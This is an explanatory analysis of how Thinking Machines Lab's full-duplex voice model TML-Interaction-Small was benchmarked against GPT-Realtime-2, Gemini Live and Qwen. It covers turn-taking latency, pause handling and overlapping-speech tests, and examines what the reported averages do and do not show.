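# How TML-Interaction-Small scored against GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini Live

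## The announcement, the models compared and the tests used

TML-Interaction-Small is a voice AI model that can listen and speak at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, announced it on 11 May 2026 in a blog post, *Interaction Models* (2026). The post compared the model's test results with those of voice models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The model began its replies 0.40 seconds after the user stopped talking and averaged 77.8 on a test of overlapping speech. These two figures headed the comparison, and each was the best in its row.

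These two figures measure timing and depend little on how much a model knows. The way most voice assistants work helps explain why timing is hard for them.

### Turn-based and full-duplex speech

Most commercial voice systems work in turns. A separate component, the voice activity detector (VAD), detects when a person starts and stops speaking. When it detects a stop, the system passes the finished utterance to the model, which produces a whole reply that the user hears as speech. The model takes in nothing new during the reply. If the user talks over it, the VAD detects the voice and cuts the reply off, then the cycle starts again with the new utterance.

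The simplest way to detect the end of a speaker's turn is with a timer. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that older systems treated a turn as over after about 300 milliseconds of silence, which worked acceptably for short commands but badly for everything else.

Suppose a user says "Book a table for", pauses for 0.8 seconds to count the guests, and continues, "six, on Friday evening". With a 300-millisecond timer, the turn ends half a second before the user resumes. The model receives only "Book a table for" and replies "For how many people?" while the user is saying "six". The VAD then detects a voice, stops the reply and passes on "six, on Friday evening" as a new request, so the exchange fails even though every component worked as intended.

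A one-second timer would fix this exchange, but every reply would then come at least a second late, and no setting in between works well. *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the gap between speakers in smooth English conversation is typically 200 to 250 milliseconds. The pauses collected for the paper's own tests, all within a single speaker's turn, last 0.4 to 1.0 seconds. People can therefore pause for longer in the middle of a sentence than they take to answer each other, so the length of a silence is a poor guide to whether someone has finished.

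Newer detectors use more than silence. OpenAI offers a "semantic VAD", which estimates from the words whether the speaker is done, so it would probably not treat "Book a table for" as a complete request. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) used this setting to test OpenAI's GPT-realtime. In the notes to its results table, Thinking Machines Lab does not state which detector setting it chose for the OpenAI models. This is unfortunate, because a turn-based system's score on a timing test depends partly on its detector.

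A full-duplex model doesn't need a detector to determine when it should speak. TML-Interaction-Small processes 200 milliseconds of input, generates 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats this until the conversation ends. Thinking Machines calls each of these slices a micro-turn, and its output can be speech or silence. In the restaurant example, the 0.8-second pause fills four micro-turns. A well-trained model would output silence in all four because the sentence is unfinished after "for", so it wouldn't talk over the user when they say "six". The same loop allows the model to say "uh-huh" while the user talks, or to translate a speaker live.

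Strictly speaking, this is still a kind of alternation, because input and output slices follow each other in one sequence, but the slices are short enough that the effect is close to simultaneous. Lu and colleagues warn that designs that alternate between chunks in this way can do well on a test of how fast a system stops talking without making real use of what the user said. None of the public benchmarks covered in the survey tests for this.

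The design makes good timing possible, but the model has to learn it in training. In their survey, Lu and colleagues compare two earlier models from the same architectural family, Mini-Omni2 and OmniFlatten. OmniFlatten's developers claim that it can handle backchannels (short signs of listening such as "uh-huh") and sustained simultaneous speech, while Mini-Omni2 shows neither ability. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. A developer's statement that a model is full-duplex is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave, so the model has to be tested.

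People also use "full-duplex" differently. Lin and colleagues list Gemini Live and GPT-4o's voice mode among commercial systems with full-duplex abilities because users can interrupt them. Thinking Machines reserves the term for models that handle the timing themselves, and treats the big commercial products as turn-based. OpenAI's usage is closer to that of Thinking Machines. vc.ru's *Thinking Machines бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати впервые анонсировала свою разработку* notes that OpenAI advertises GPT-Realtime-2's real-time reaction to interruptions but does not call the model full-duplex.

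### TML-Interaction-Small and its background model

The model has 276 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only about 12 billion are active at a time because it is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts at each step. This matters for the timing tests because the model has to finish processing each micro-turn before the next one is due. Thinking Machines Lab has larger models but considers them too slow for live conversation at present.

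A model on that schedule has little time to reason, so TML-Interaction-Small passes harder work to a slower background model, which reasons at length, searches the web and uses other tools. The background model receives the full conversation so far, not just a single question. Meanwhile, the first model keeps talking and listening, and works the results into the conversation as they arrive. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* describes the aim as combining a fast model's response speed with the depth of a reasoning model.

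Other groups have built similar splits, and Thinking Machines credits several predecessors. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* describes a system in which the front model says something like "Let me pull that up" while the back model carries out the request. A user of such a system hears a quick first response even when the answer isn't ready, so a useful answer can come long after the first word.

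### The rival models

The main results table has one column for TML-Interaction-Small and six for four rival models. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, listed in the post as GPT-realtime-2.0, has two columns, one with its thinking setting at minimal and one at xhigh. Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview also has two, at minimal and high. OpenAI's older GPT-realtime-1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 OMNI-plus-realtime have one each.

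The thinking setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning helps with difficult questions but delays the reply. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this trade-off for GPT-Realtime-2, which scores higher on reasoning at the high setting than at minimal but takes longer to produce audio.

Thinking Machines Lab groups the table's seven columns under two headings, "Thinking" for GPT-Realtime-2 at xhigh and Gemini at high, and "Instant" for the other five, including TML-Interaction-Small. Each row marks the best score overall and the best among the instant models, so the lab's model can be marked as the best instant model even where a thinking model scores better.

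According to vc.ru, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 on 7 May 2026, four days before the comparison appeared. Unless Thinking Machines had early access, it ran all its tests of that model within those four days. Google's model had been available for longer, and Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had tested it by April in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, under the name Gemini Live 3.1.

None of the four rivals is full-duplex in Thinking Machines' sense of the word. The post mentions Moshi, PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat, which are full-duplex, but sets them aside as smaller systems whose developers cared more about latency than intelligence. That may be a fair description, but it leaves the table comparing one full-duplex model with several turn-based ones, and the table doesn't show whether TML-Interaction-Small has better timing than Moshi.

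### What the tests measure and who ran them

The post reports results on the following tests.

| Test | Input | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Duplex-Bench v1 | Speech | Time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 | Speech that overlaps the model's own | Reactions to interruptions, backchannels, talk meant for someone else, and background voices |
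| Full-Duplex-Bench v3 | Hesitant speech, with tools available | Tasks completed and quality of the response |
| QIVD | Video with a spoken question | Correct answers about what the video shows |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Speech | Reasoning and instruction following over several turns |
| Big Bench Audio | Spoken questions | Reasoning |
| IFEval | Speech in one version, text in another | Obedience to precise instructions |
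| HarmBench | Text | Refusal of harmful requests |
| TimeSpeak | Speech | Speaking at times the user has set |
| CueSpeak | Speech | Speaking on a verbal cue while the user is still talking |
| RepCount-A | Video | Counting repeated movements as they happen |
| ProactiveVideoQA | Video | Answering at the moment the answer becomes visible |
| Charades | Video | Saying when an action starts and stops |

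In the main table, Thinking Machines classes the first four as "streaming" tests and the next four as "turn-based". In a streaming test, the recording plays to the model in real time while the tester captures the model's response, so a model can speak too early or too late. In QIVD, for example, each clip shows someone performing an action and asking a question aloud. The lab sends the clip from the beginning, and the model has to work out when the question has ended. In the turn-based tests, the model gets a complete request and only the content of its answer counts. The last five tests in the list measure abilities that the lab thinks existing benchmarks miss. It wrote TimeSpeak and CueSpeak itself and adapted the three video tests from other people's work.

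Thinking Machines Lab took the rivals' Audio MultiChallenge scores from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, and their Big Bench Audio scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm. It credits no outside tester for the other rows, which include both headline results, so it appears to have measured both its own model and the rivals itself in those rows.

Where the lab ran all the tests, the conditions were presumably the same for every model, but the lab had an interest in the result. Where it borrowed a rival's scores from another organisation, nobody can suspect it of handicapping that rival, but the two organisations may have tested differently, so a lead of a point or two means little.

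Qwen has no Audio MultiChallenge score because Scale AI, the source of those scores, does not list its model. The Big Bench Audio score in GPT-Realtime-2's xhigh column comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran the model at the lower "high" setting.

An asterisk on a TML-Interaction-Small score means the lab ran the test with the background model switched on, which it did for tests that call for reasoning or tools. Both of its Full-Duplex-Bench v3 scores have an asterisk. Big Bench Audio has two scores, one for the interaction model alone and an asterisked one for both models together. All of these scores are listed under the "instant" heading, but the asterisked ones come from two models, one of which can reason at length, while the instant rivals in the same row could do almost no reasoning. The thinking columns are therefore the fairer comparison for the asterisked scores.

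### Two benchmarks with nearly the same name

Three of the post's tests, which it calls "FD-bench", come from Full-Duplex-Bench, a series by Guan-Ting Lin of National Taiwan University and colleagues at several other institutions. The first version dates from March 2025. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) added overlapping speech that July, and version 3, which includes tool-using tasks, followed in April 2026.

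Thinking Machines reports no result for version 2, in which an automated examiner holds a multi-turn conversation with the model. The versions it did use play fixed recordings, which, unlike a real user, don't change in response to what the model says.

FD-Bench is a separate project with almost the same name. Peng, Chao and colleagues built it at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and at Alibaba, and described it in *FD-Bench* (2025), published in the same month as Lin's version 1.5. They had GPT-4o write 293 conversations with about 1,200 interruptions, turned the user's side into synthetic speech, sometimes with added noise, and played it to three open models: Moshi, Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5. Their measures include how often a user manages to interrupt the model and how often noise sets off a false interruption. Lu and colleagues warn that the two series measure different things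 and that their numbers are not directly comparable.

Thinking Machines means Lin's series, the only one with versions 1, 1.5 and 3. The four overlap scenarios in the post are also the four in Lin's version 1.5.

Some coverage of the launch wrongly described FD-bench as a test that Thinking Machines had designed. The series began more than a year before the announcement, and the researchers who created it list universities and the chip maker NVIDIA as their employers. Thinking Machines only ran the tests. Lin's group has published the code and data for versions 1 and 1.5, so anyone with access to a voice model can repeat the measurements behind the headline figures. In May 2026, outsiders could do this only for the rival models, because Thinking Machines had not yet given them access to TML-Interaction-Small. The company promised a limited preview in the following months.

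## Response time on Full-Duplex-Bench v1

The 0.40-second response time comes from the first version of Lin's benchmark, whose four parts test whether a model stays quiet while the user pauses, gives backchannels while the user talks, starts promptly when the user finishes, and copes with an interruption. The test of prompt starts, called "smooth turn-taking", measures turn-taking latency and takeover rate. Turn-taking latency is the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the model's. Takeover rate is the share of clips in which the model starts a turn of its own. Thinking Machines Lab published only the latency from version 1.

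### How the test works

The turn-taking part uses 119 clips from CANDOR, an 850-hour collection of unscripted conversations. Each speaker is on a separate channel, so testers can play one person's side to a model without the other person's replies.

Lin and colleagues searched automatically for moments where the original speakers changed turns cleanly. Each turn had to last more than four seconds, the speakers could not overlap, and the gap between turns had to be under 0.4 seconds. They checked the results by hand, then added five seconds of silence to the end of each clip to give the model time to reply.

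The tester streams the clip to the model and records the model's output on the same timeline. An NVIDIA speech recogniser transcribes the recording and timestamps the start and end of each word. The latency for the clip is the start time of the model's reply minus the marked end time of the user's turn.

The scoring program also checks whether the model took the turn. Silence doesn't count as a takeover, nor does a backchannel, which Lin and colleagues define as a single word lasting less than a second. Any other speech counts, whatever its content, so "Right, let me think" ends the response-time measurement just as a full answer would.

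A model can also start too early. JSALT's *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs* is an archive from a speech research project that reran the benchmark on several open models in 2026. It notes that a single clip's latency can be negative and that the official average counts such clips as zero. Here is an invented example with three clips.

| Clip | User's turn ends | Model starts | Difference | Counted as |
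|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 s | 6.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| B | 8.0 s | 8.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| C | 7.0 s | 6.4 s | −0.6 s | 0 s |

The average is 1.2 divided by 3, or 0.40 seconds. Talking over the user's last words in clip C improved the model's score, since clips A and B alone average 0.6 seconds. A model could therefore match TML-Interaction-Small's figure without ever giving a properly timed reply in under half a second. Nothing suggests this happened, but the average alone isn't enough to rule it out.

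If we added a fourth clip in which the model never replied, the average latency would stay at 0.40 seconds, because Lin and colleagues calculate it only over clips where the model took the turn. The missing reply would instead lower the takeover rate from 100% to 75%.

When Lin and colleagues tested an earlier Gemini Live model in 2025, it averaged 1.301 seconds but took the turn in only 65.5% of the clips. The average therefore covers about 78 clips and leaves out the other 41. If each of those 41 counted as the full five seconds of silence, the average would be about 2.6 seconds. Any model in Thinking Machines' table could also have missed turns that its average leaves out, which would make it look faster than it feels to use.

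### The seven results

Thinking Machines Lab reported these averages.

| Model | Thinking setting | Turn-taking latency |
|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | Instant | 0.40 s |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | Minimal | 0.57 s |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Instant | 0.59 s |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | High | 0.94 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 1.18 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | xhigh | 1.63 s |
| Qwen 3.5 OMNI-plus-realtime | Instant | 2.14 s |

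The 0.40 has no asterisk, so the interaction model achieved it without the background model.

TML-Interaction-Small responds 0.17 seconds faster than Gemini at the minimal setting and 0.19 seconds faster than GPT-realtime-1.5. Both leads are shorter than one 200-millisecond micro-turn. They could still be real, since averaging over many clips can reveal differences that small, but that depends on how much the reply times vary from clip to clip, which the lab doesn't report.

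Whether the 0.17-second lead could be chance depends on how much the reply times varied. If both models answered all 119 clips and their reply times had a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 0.5 × √(2/119), or about 0.06 seconds, and the lead would be unlikely to be chance. With a standard deviation of one second, the standard error would be 0.13 seconds and the lead could easily be chance. The leads over GPT-Realtime-2 and Qwen are large enough that this variation hardly matters.

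Surprisingly, GPT-Realtime-2 took twice as long to respond as its predecessor, GPT-realtime-1.5, even with minimal thinking. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* compared TML-Interaction-Small's 0.40 seconds with Gemini's 0.57 and GPT-Realtime-2's 1.18, but left out GPT-realtime-1.5, which makes OpenAI look much further behind.

Thinking Machines doesn't explain the slowdown. It probably isn't caused by a fault in the lab's set-up, since *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives a similar 1.12 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal effort. The new model may do some reasoning even at that setting, or its detector may wait longer before marking the user's turn as finished.

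### Compared with people

TML-Interaction-Small's average response time is about twice the typical human gap of 200 to 250 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues selected only test clips in which the human gap was under 0.4 seconds. On these clips, the model's average response time is about as long as the slowest human reply they allowed.

The selection also makes the clips easier than ordinary conversation in one respect. If the other person started speaking within 0.4 seconds, the words or intonation presumably made the end of the turn fairly obvious. Turns that trail off, where a human listener would hesitate, are mostly missing.

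Lin and colleagues cite Gail Jefferson's finding that people treat about one second as the natural upper limit for a silence in English conversation. GPT-Realtime-2 exceeded that limit at both settings, as did Qwen, and Gemini with high thinking came just under it. After a silence that long, a person might well wonder whether the other side had heard, so the difference between 0.57 and 1.18 seconds probably matters more to a user than the difference between 0.40 and 0.57.

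### Where the delay comes from

In a turn-based system, the delay is roughly the sum of the silence the voice activity detector waits for, any reasoning time, the time needed to compute the first sound, and the audio's travel time over the network.

Response time can't be shorter than the detector's wait, however fast the model is. If Gemini's detector waited 0.3 seconds, for example, everything else would have taken 0.27 seconds of its 0.57-second response time.

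Detectors that use more than silence still take time. Sesame's *TurnBench*, a public leaderboard for turn-taking, measures how quickly models detect the end of a turn or an interruption. The top entries take about 250 to 770 milliseconds. If a system waits for its detector before preparing an answer, this entire delay is added to its response time.

*TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which this wait makes up most of the response time. After 100 milliseconds of silence, its detector triggers a second check, in which the language model estimates from the words whether the user has finished. If the sentence seems incomplete, the system stays quiet. On the v1 turn-taking clips, the two versions of the model averaged 1.21 and 1.24 seconds, which the paper attributes to waiting for the detector and then consulting the model. In return, the two versions took the turn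 in 39% and 32% of natural pauses, far less often than most of the fast open models.

Raising the reasoning setting from minimal to xhigh added 0.45 seconds to GPT-Realtime-2's average response time, and raising it from minimal to high added 0.37 seconds to Gemini Live's. These increases are modest, probably because CANDOR consists of casual chat, which gives a model little to reason about. A user who asks a difficult question may wait much longer than the v1 averages.

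The effect of network delay is the hardest part to judge, because the lab doesn't say where it ran the tests or whether it corrected for distance. The rivals are commercial services, so the lab presumably had to send and receive their audio over the internet, while its own model ran on machines it controlled. If the test program ran close to those machines, some of the 0.17-second lead over Gemini could come from shorter network delay. Elsewhere in the post, the lab warns that its model needs a reliable connection and that the experience gets much worse without one.

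TASTE2 shows that users can wait much longer for a reply than the latency measured on a benchmark. Its developers also timed the complete voice assistant, including the connection and speech synthesis, from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of the reply. The average was 2.7 seconds, more than twice the model's v1 latency, and most of the extra time came from generating the speech. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the complete system was tested on different recordings, between 4 and 60 seconds long, but the gap is large enough to matter.

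A full-duplex model doesn't wait for a detector, but processing audio in slices causes a smaller delay. Suppose a user stops talking partway through one of TML-Interaction-Small's 200-millisecond slices. The model receives the end of the sentence when that slice is complete, 0 to 200 milliseconds later. If it then listens to one full slice of silence to make sure the user has finished, the reply starts 200 to 400 milliseconds after the last word, or 300 on average, not counting computation or network time. That is close to the measured 0.40 seconds, although the lab hasn't published a breakdown and the model may well decide when to reply in some other way.

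Shorter slices don't automatically give faster replies. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-duplex system that works in 80-millisecond slices and averaged 0.44 seconds on the same test. One part of the system writes the words and another speaks them. The speaking part receives each word 240 milliseconds early so that it can pronounce it properly, and this delay alone accounts for more than half of the 0.44 seconds.

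The 0.44 seconds also excludes computing time, which a live service can't avoid. Chen, He and colleagues produced the audio offline, on a fixed timeline with one slice of output for each slice of input, so a slow computer wouldn't make the reply any later. They describe processing each slice within 80 milliseconds as a design requirement, not a measured result. JSALT ran PersonaPlex, NVIDIA's full-duplex model, in a similar way. Thinking Machines doesn't say whether its own 0.40 seconds includes the delays of a live connection, so a comparison with either system is uncertain by perhaps a tenth of a second or more.

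### Why latency needs the pause results

The easiest way to get low latency is to speak whenever the user falls silent, but a model that does this will also interrupt people who are only pausing to think. The pause-handling part of Full-Duplex-Bench v1 tests for this with 216 CANDOR clips that contain a natural mid-turn pause and 137 synthetic speech clips with artificial pauses. It again measures the takeover rate, but here a lower rate is better.

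The table below lists latency and both takeover rates for systems with published v1 results. dGSLM is an early research model that learned to converse from recorded phone calls, and Freeze-Omni adds speech and a turn-taking module to an existing language model. *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of PersonaPlex that can look up information during a conversation.

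| System | Latency | Took the turn after a finished turn | Took the turn in a natural pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context Spanning | 0.064 s | 89.9% | 82.4% |
| PersonaPlex | 0.070 s | 99.2% | 66.2% |
| Moshi | 0.265 s | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| dGSLM | 0.352 s | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | Not published | Not published |
| *An LLM Is All You Need* | 0.44 s | 99.7% | 26.7% |
| Freeze-Omni | 0.953 s | 33.6% | 48.1% |
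| TASTE2 (Merge version) | 1.207 s | 90.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini Live (2.0 Flash) | 1.301 s | 65.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-Realtime | 1.470 s | 100% | 12.0% |

Moshi and three other systems have clearly lower latency than TML-Interaction-Small, and none of the four is in the lab's own table. But Moshi took the turn in 98% of the natural pauses, slightly more often than when the user had finished. It hardly distinguished between the two cases, so its latency of 0.265 seconds is very weak evidence that it can judge the end of a turn.

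All four systems that were faster than TML-Interaction-Small interrupted at least 66% of the natural pauses, and all the slower ones interrupted fewer than half. GPT-Realtime, whose results come from the benchmark's public table as reproduced by Chen, He and colleagues, was the slowest and interrupted the smallest share of pauses. Some of GPT-Realtime-2's 1.18-second delay may therefore come from waiting to avoid interrupting, which would help users who hesitate a lot, but the post gives no pause results that would settle this.

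Different research groups produced these results, and the systems differ in many other ways, so the pattern could have other causes. JSALT's archive has a cleaner comparison, in which the project ran PersonaPlex twice with the same instructions and random seed and changed only the short voice sample that determines how the model sounds. With one voice, the model responded in 0.401 seconds on average and interrupted the speaker by taking the turn in 34% of natural pauses. With the other, it responded in 0.020 seconds on average and interrupted in 72% of them.

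The most extreme result in the archive came from a version of PersonaPlex that the project had trained further with reinforcement learning. It took the turn every time the user finished, with an average latency of 0.000 seconds, a perfect score on both turn-taking measures. An average of zero means it had started talking by the end of the user's turn in essentially every clip. It also took the turn in 99% of natural pauses.

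Even the pause results don't always show when a model speaks early. Another version in the archive interrupted only about a quarter of the natural pauses, but its average latency was 0.007 seconds. Since early starts count as zero, almost all its replies must have begun at or before the end of the user's turn.

*M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Japanese telecoms company NTT, criticises this part of the v1 scoring because it can count speech from any point before the end of the user's turn as a takeover, which raises the takeover rate and lowers the latency. A model that starts speaking three seconds early gets the same zero latency as one that starts a tenth of a second early.

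Small overlaps are normal between people, so penalizing every early start would also be wrong. Fukuda and colleagues accept replies that begin up to 0.4 seconds before the end of the turn and don't count earlier ones as responses to it. Under their rule, the reply in clip C of the example above, which started 0.6 seconds early, wouldn't count, so the average latency would rise from 0.40 to 0.60 seconds and the takeover rate would fall from 100% to 67%. They also measure how far a model's timing is from that of the human speaker in the original conversation, so replying faster than a person would doesn't improve a model's score.

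Other recent benchmarks report early speech as a separate number. *DuplexLedger* (2026) gives the share of turns in which the assistant starts before the user has finished, and separates these from cases where it was still talking from the previous turn. Sesame's leaderboard lists false alarms beside latency and ranks models by how many real events they catch. Its entries suggest that speed doesn't always require giving up accuracy. One model reacts in 254 milliseconds with a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, while the top-ranked model takes 619 milliseconds with a rate of 6.5% but catches slightly more real events.

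TML-Interaction-Small's latency of 0.40 seconds is compatible with either good or poor pause handling. PersonaPlex with the calmer voice had the same latency and interrupted about a third of the natural pauses. The system by Chen, He and colleagues was almost as fast and interrupted about a quarter, while dGSLM, which had a similar latency, interrupted nearly all of them. Thinking Machines says its model can tell whether a speaker is thinking or yielding the turn, and the benchmark's 216 natural-pause clips would have tested that.

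## Handling overlapping speech on Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5

Version 1.5 tests what a model does when another voice comes in while the model is talking, whereas the turn-taking and pause clips in version 1 test what it does when the user falls silent. Lin and colleagues cite research that finds overlapping speech in more than 40% of conversational turns, so a voice assistant that can't handle it will often have problems.

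When someone speaks while the model is talking, it has to judge whether to stop or keep talking, because the person may be interrupting it or may not be addressing it at all. TML-Interaction-Small averaged 77.8 on Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5.

### The four scenarios

For each scenario, the table gives an invented example, the number of clips in the benchmark, and the response Lin and colleagues want. In each example, a user has asked how to poach an egg and the model is halfway through explaining.

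| Scenario | Speech that overlaps the explanation | Clips | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interruption | "Wait, can I do this in a microwave?" | 200 | Respond |
| User backchannel | "Mm-hmm" | 99 | Resume |
| Talking to someone else | "Grandma, your glasses are upstairs" | 100 | Resume |
| Background speech | A stranger nearby: "The last train is at six" | 100 | Resume |

"Resume" also covers a model that never stopped speaking. When the user talks to someone else or there is a voice in the background, Lin and colleagues also accept a brief check from the model, such as "Were you talking to me?"

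All the overlapping speech is synthetic. The interruptions and backchannels have the same voice and sound quality as the user's original question, so a model can tell the two apart only by their words, length and intonation.

For talk directed at someone else, Lin and colleagues kept the user's voice but made it sound as if the user had turned away from the device. They lowered the volume by 8 decibels (to about 40% of the original amplitude), dulled the high frequencies and added two faint reflections. For background speech, they used a different voice, made it 15 decibels quieter, muffled it and added an echo.

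These scenarios aren't equally hard for a turn-based system. A basic voice activity detector reacts to any voice, so it treats both "mm-hmm" and the stranger's train times as interruptions. But the survey by Lu and colleagues describes detectors that respond only to one speaker's voice, and Alibaba was using one in its customer service system by 2022. Such a detector could filter out the stranger, but probably not the remark to Grandma, because the user is the one speaking.

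### How the test scores a reply

The tester streams the user's recorded question, and the overlapping speech arrives while the model is answering. As in version 1, a speech recogniser transcribes what the model said, but here GPT-4o then reads the transcript and gives the model's behaviour after the overlap one of four labels:

- **Respond:** the model addresses what the other voice said ("Yes, but cover the egg with water first").
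- **Resume:** it ignores the other voice and continues the explanation.
- **Uncertain:** it expresses confusion ("Could you repeat that?").
- **Unknown:** it says something irrelevant or stays silent.

A separate program detects when each side is speaking, which gives two measures of timing:

stop latency = time the model stops speaking − time the overlapping speech starts

response latency = time the model next starts speaking − time the overlapping speech ends

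If the microwave question lasts from 10.0 to 12.0 seconds, and the model stops talking at 10.3 seconds and starts answering at 13.2, the stop latency is 0.3 seconds and the response latency is 1.2 seconds. Both should be short after an interruption. In the other three scenarios, the stop latency should be long because the model has no reason to stop, but the response latency should be short. Lin and colleagues consider a response latency of up to about 1.5 seconds typical of a human-like recovery.

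Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 also compares how the model sounds before and after an interruption. People often speak a little faster and at a higher pitch when they resume speaking. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime sped up by 19 words per minute and raised its pitch slightly, while Moshi sped up by about 60, which Lin and colleagues describe as hurried. Thinking Machines reports neither these measurements nor any latencies from v1.5.

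### The lab's averages

Thinking Machines Lab published a single number for each model and setting.

| Model | Thinking setting | v1.5 average |
|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | Instant | 77.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | Minimal | 54.3 |
| GPT-realtime-1.5 | Instant | 48.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | xhigh | 47.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 46.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview | High | 45.5 |
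| Qwen 3.5 OMNI-plus-realtime | Instant | 39.0 |

The interaction model achieved its 77.8 without the background model.

The lab doesn't explain in its post what it averaged. The benchmark paper defines no overall score, and this row of the lab's main table is labeled only "Average", while every other row gives a measure and a unit. The most natural guess is that the lab took the percentage of clips with the wanted response in each scenario and averaged the four percentages. It could also have weighted the scenarios by their number of clips, given credit for "uncertain" responses or included the latencies.

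If the guess is right, TML-Interaction-Small's lead is far too large to be chance. With this many clips, the standard error of one model's average is at most about 2.3 points, and that of the difference between two models about 3.3 points. TML-Interaction-Small leads the best rival by 23.5 points. The OpenAI results, on the other hand, are all within 1.5 points of each other, so they don't show whether GPT-Realtime-2 handles overlap better or worse than its predecessor. (GPT-Realtime-2 did lead on the different subset of Full-Duplex-Bench that Artificial Analysis uses.)

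More reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-Realtime-2's score but lowered Gemini's by 8.8 points, a drop that is probably not due to chance. The extra thinking time may have lowered Gemini's score by leaving more silences after the overlap, which the judge labels "unknown". The scores for each scenario might show whether this happened, but the lab hasn't published them.

Gemini's drop also affects how big the lead looks in news coverage. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares TML-Interaction-Small's 77.8 with 47.8 for GPT-Realtime-2 and 45.5 for Gemini, both at their highest thinking settings, though it uses their minimal settings for response time. It therefore shows a 30-point lead on overlap and omits the 54.3 that Gemini scored with less thinking.

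### How much depends on the average

The benchmark paper's 2025 results show why the missing formula matters. The models are old now, but Lin and colleagues published their scores for each scenario. In the table below, the middle four columns give the percentage of clips with the wanted response. We calculated the two averages from those percentages.

| System | Interruption | Backchannel | Talking to someone else | Background speech | Plain mean | Weighted by clips |
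|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 77.5 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33 | 93 | 99 | 30 | 63.8 | 57.5 |
| Freeze-Omni | 72 | 80 | 25 | 25 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78 | 70 | 2 | 4 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| Moshi | 50 | 6 | 19 | 7 | 20.5 | 26.4 |

Nova Sonic's unweighted mean is (24 + 98 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 77.5, nearly the same score that Thinking Machines reports for its own model. But Nova Sonic responded to only 24% of real interruptions. In 71% of them it carried on with what it had been saying, which most users would find frustrating.

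The plain mean favors models that keep talking, because that is the right response in three of the four scenarios. A model that ignored the user once it had started talking would score 0 on interruptions and 100 on everything else, for a mean of 75.0. A model that responded to every voice would get the opposite scores and a mean of 25.0, even though neither model distinguishes between kinds of overlap.

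Weighting each category by its number of clips reduces this gap because interruptions make up 200 of the 499 clips. The model that ignores all overlapping speech would then score 59.9, and the one that responds to all of it would score 40.1. Nova Sonic's score falls by almost 11 points, while GPT-4o Realtime's rises by about 8.

The weights can change which system ranks first. Suppose interruptions count for some share of the total and the other scenarios split the rest equally. Nova Sonic is first when that share is below 52%, Freeze-Omni is first between 52% and 75%, and GPT-4o Realtime is first above 75%.

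The right weighting depends on the product. In their paper on v1, Lin and colleagues call their metrics descriptive and let developers decide which behaviours matter most for an application. A driver who says "wait" to a navigation system needs it to stop at once, so interruptions should count for a lot there. In a crowded kitchen, an assistant should get more credit for continuing to talk when people nearby speak to each other.

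If TML-Interaction-Small's score of 77.8 is a plain mean of the four scenarios, the model could have responded to as few as 11% of interruptions, provided it was perfect in the other three. If the lab weighted the scenarios by number of clips, the minimum is about 45%. Thinking Machines says the model scores well in all four, which would rule out such uneven results, but it gives no figures to support this.

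The 2025 averages also can't be compared directly with the lab's, because the lab may have calculated its average differently or connected to the models with different settings. Gemini 2.0 Flash Live has a plain mean of 63.8 and the newer Gemini scored at most 54.3, but the difference doesn't establish that Google's model got worse.

### Yielding quickly or holding the floor

Lin and colleagues found that systems that were good at stopping when the user interrupted also tended to respond to speech that wasn't meant for them. GPT-4o Realtime, the clearest example of a system that yields quickly, had the highest response rate for interruptions and stopped an average of 0.23 seconds after they began. But it stopped just as fast in the other scenarios, after 0.18 to 0.21 seconds, and answered 91% of the remarks meant for someone else and 93% of the background speech.

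Stopping that fast leaves little time to hear what the other person is saying. In the egg example, 0.2 seconds is long enough to hear part of "wait" or "mm-hmm", but far too short to tell that a sentence is about Grandma's glasses. The similar stop times in all four scenarios are consistent with a detector that reacts to any speech-like sound, though the paper didn't test the cause.

Nova Sonic and Gemini did the opposite. When a user actually interrupted, they kept talking for about 2.2 seconds and took more than 2.6 seconds after the interruption ended to start speaking again. The advantage was that they also kept talking through almost every backchannel and nearly all the talk directed at someone else.

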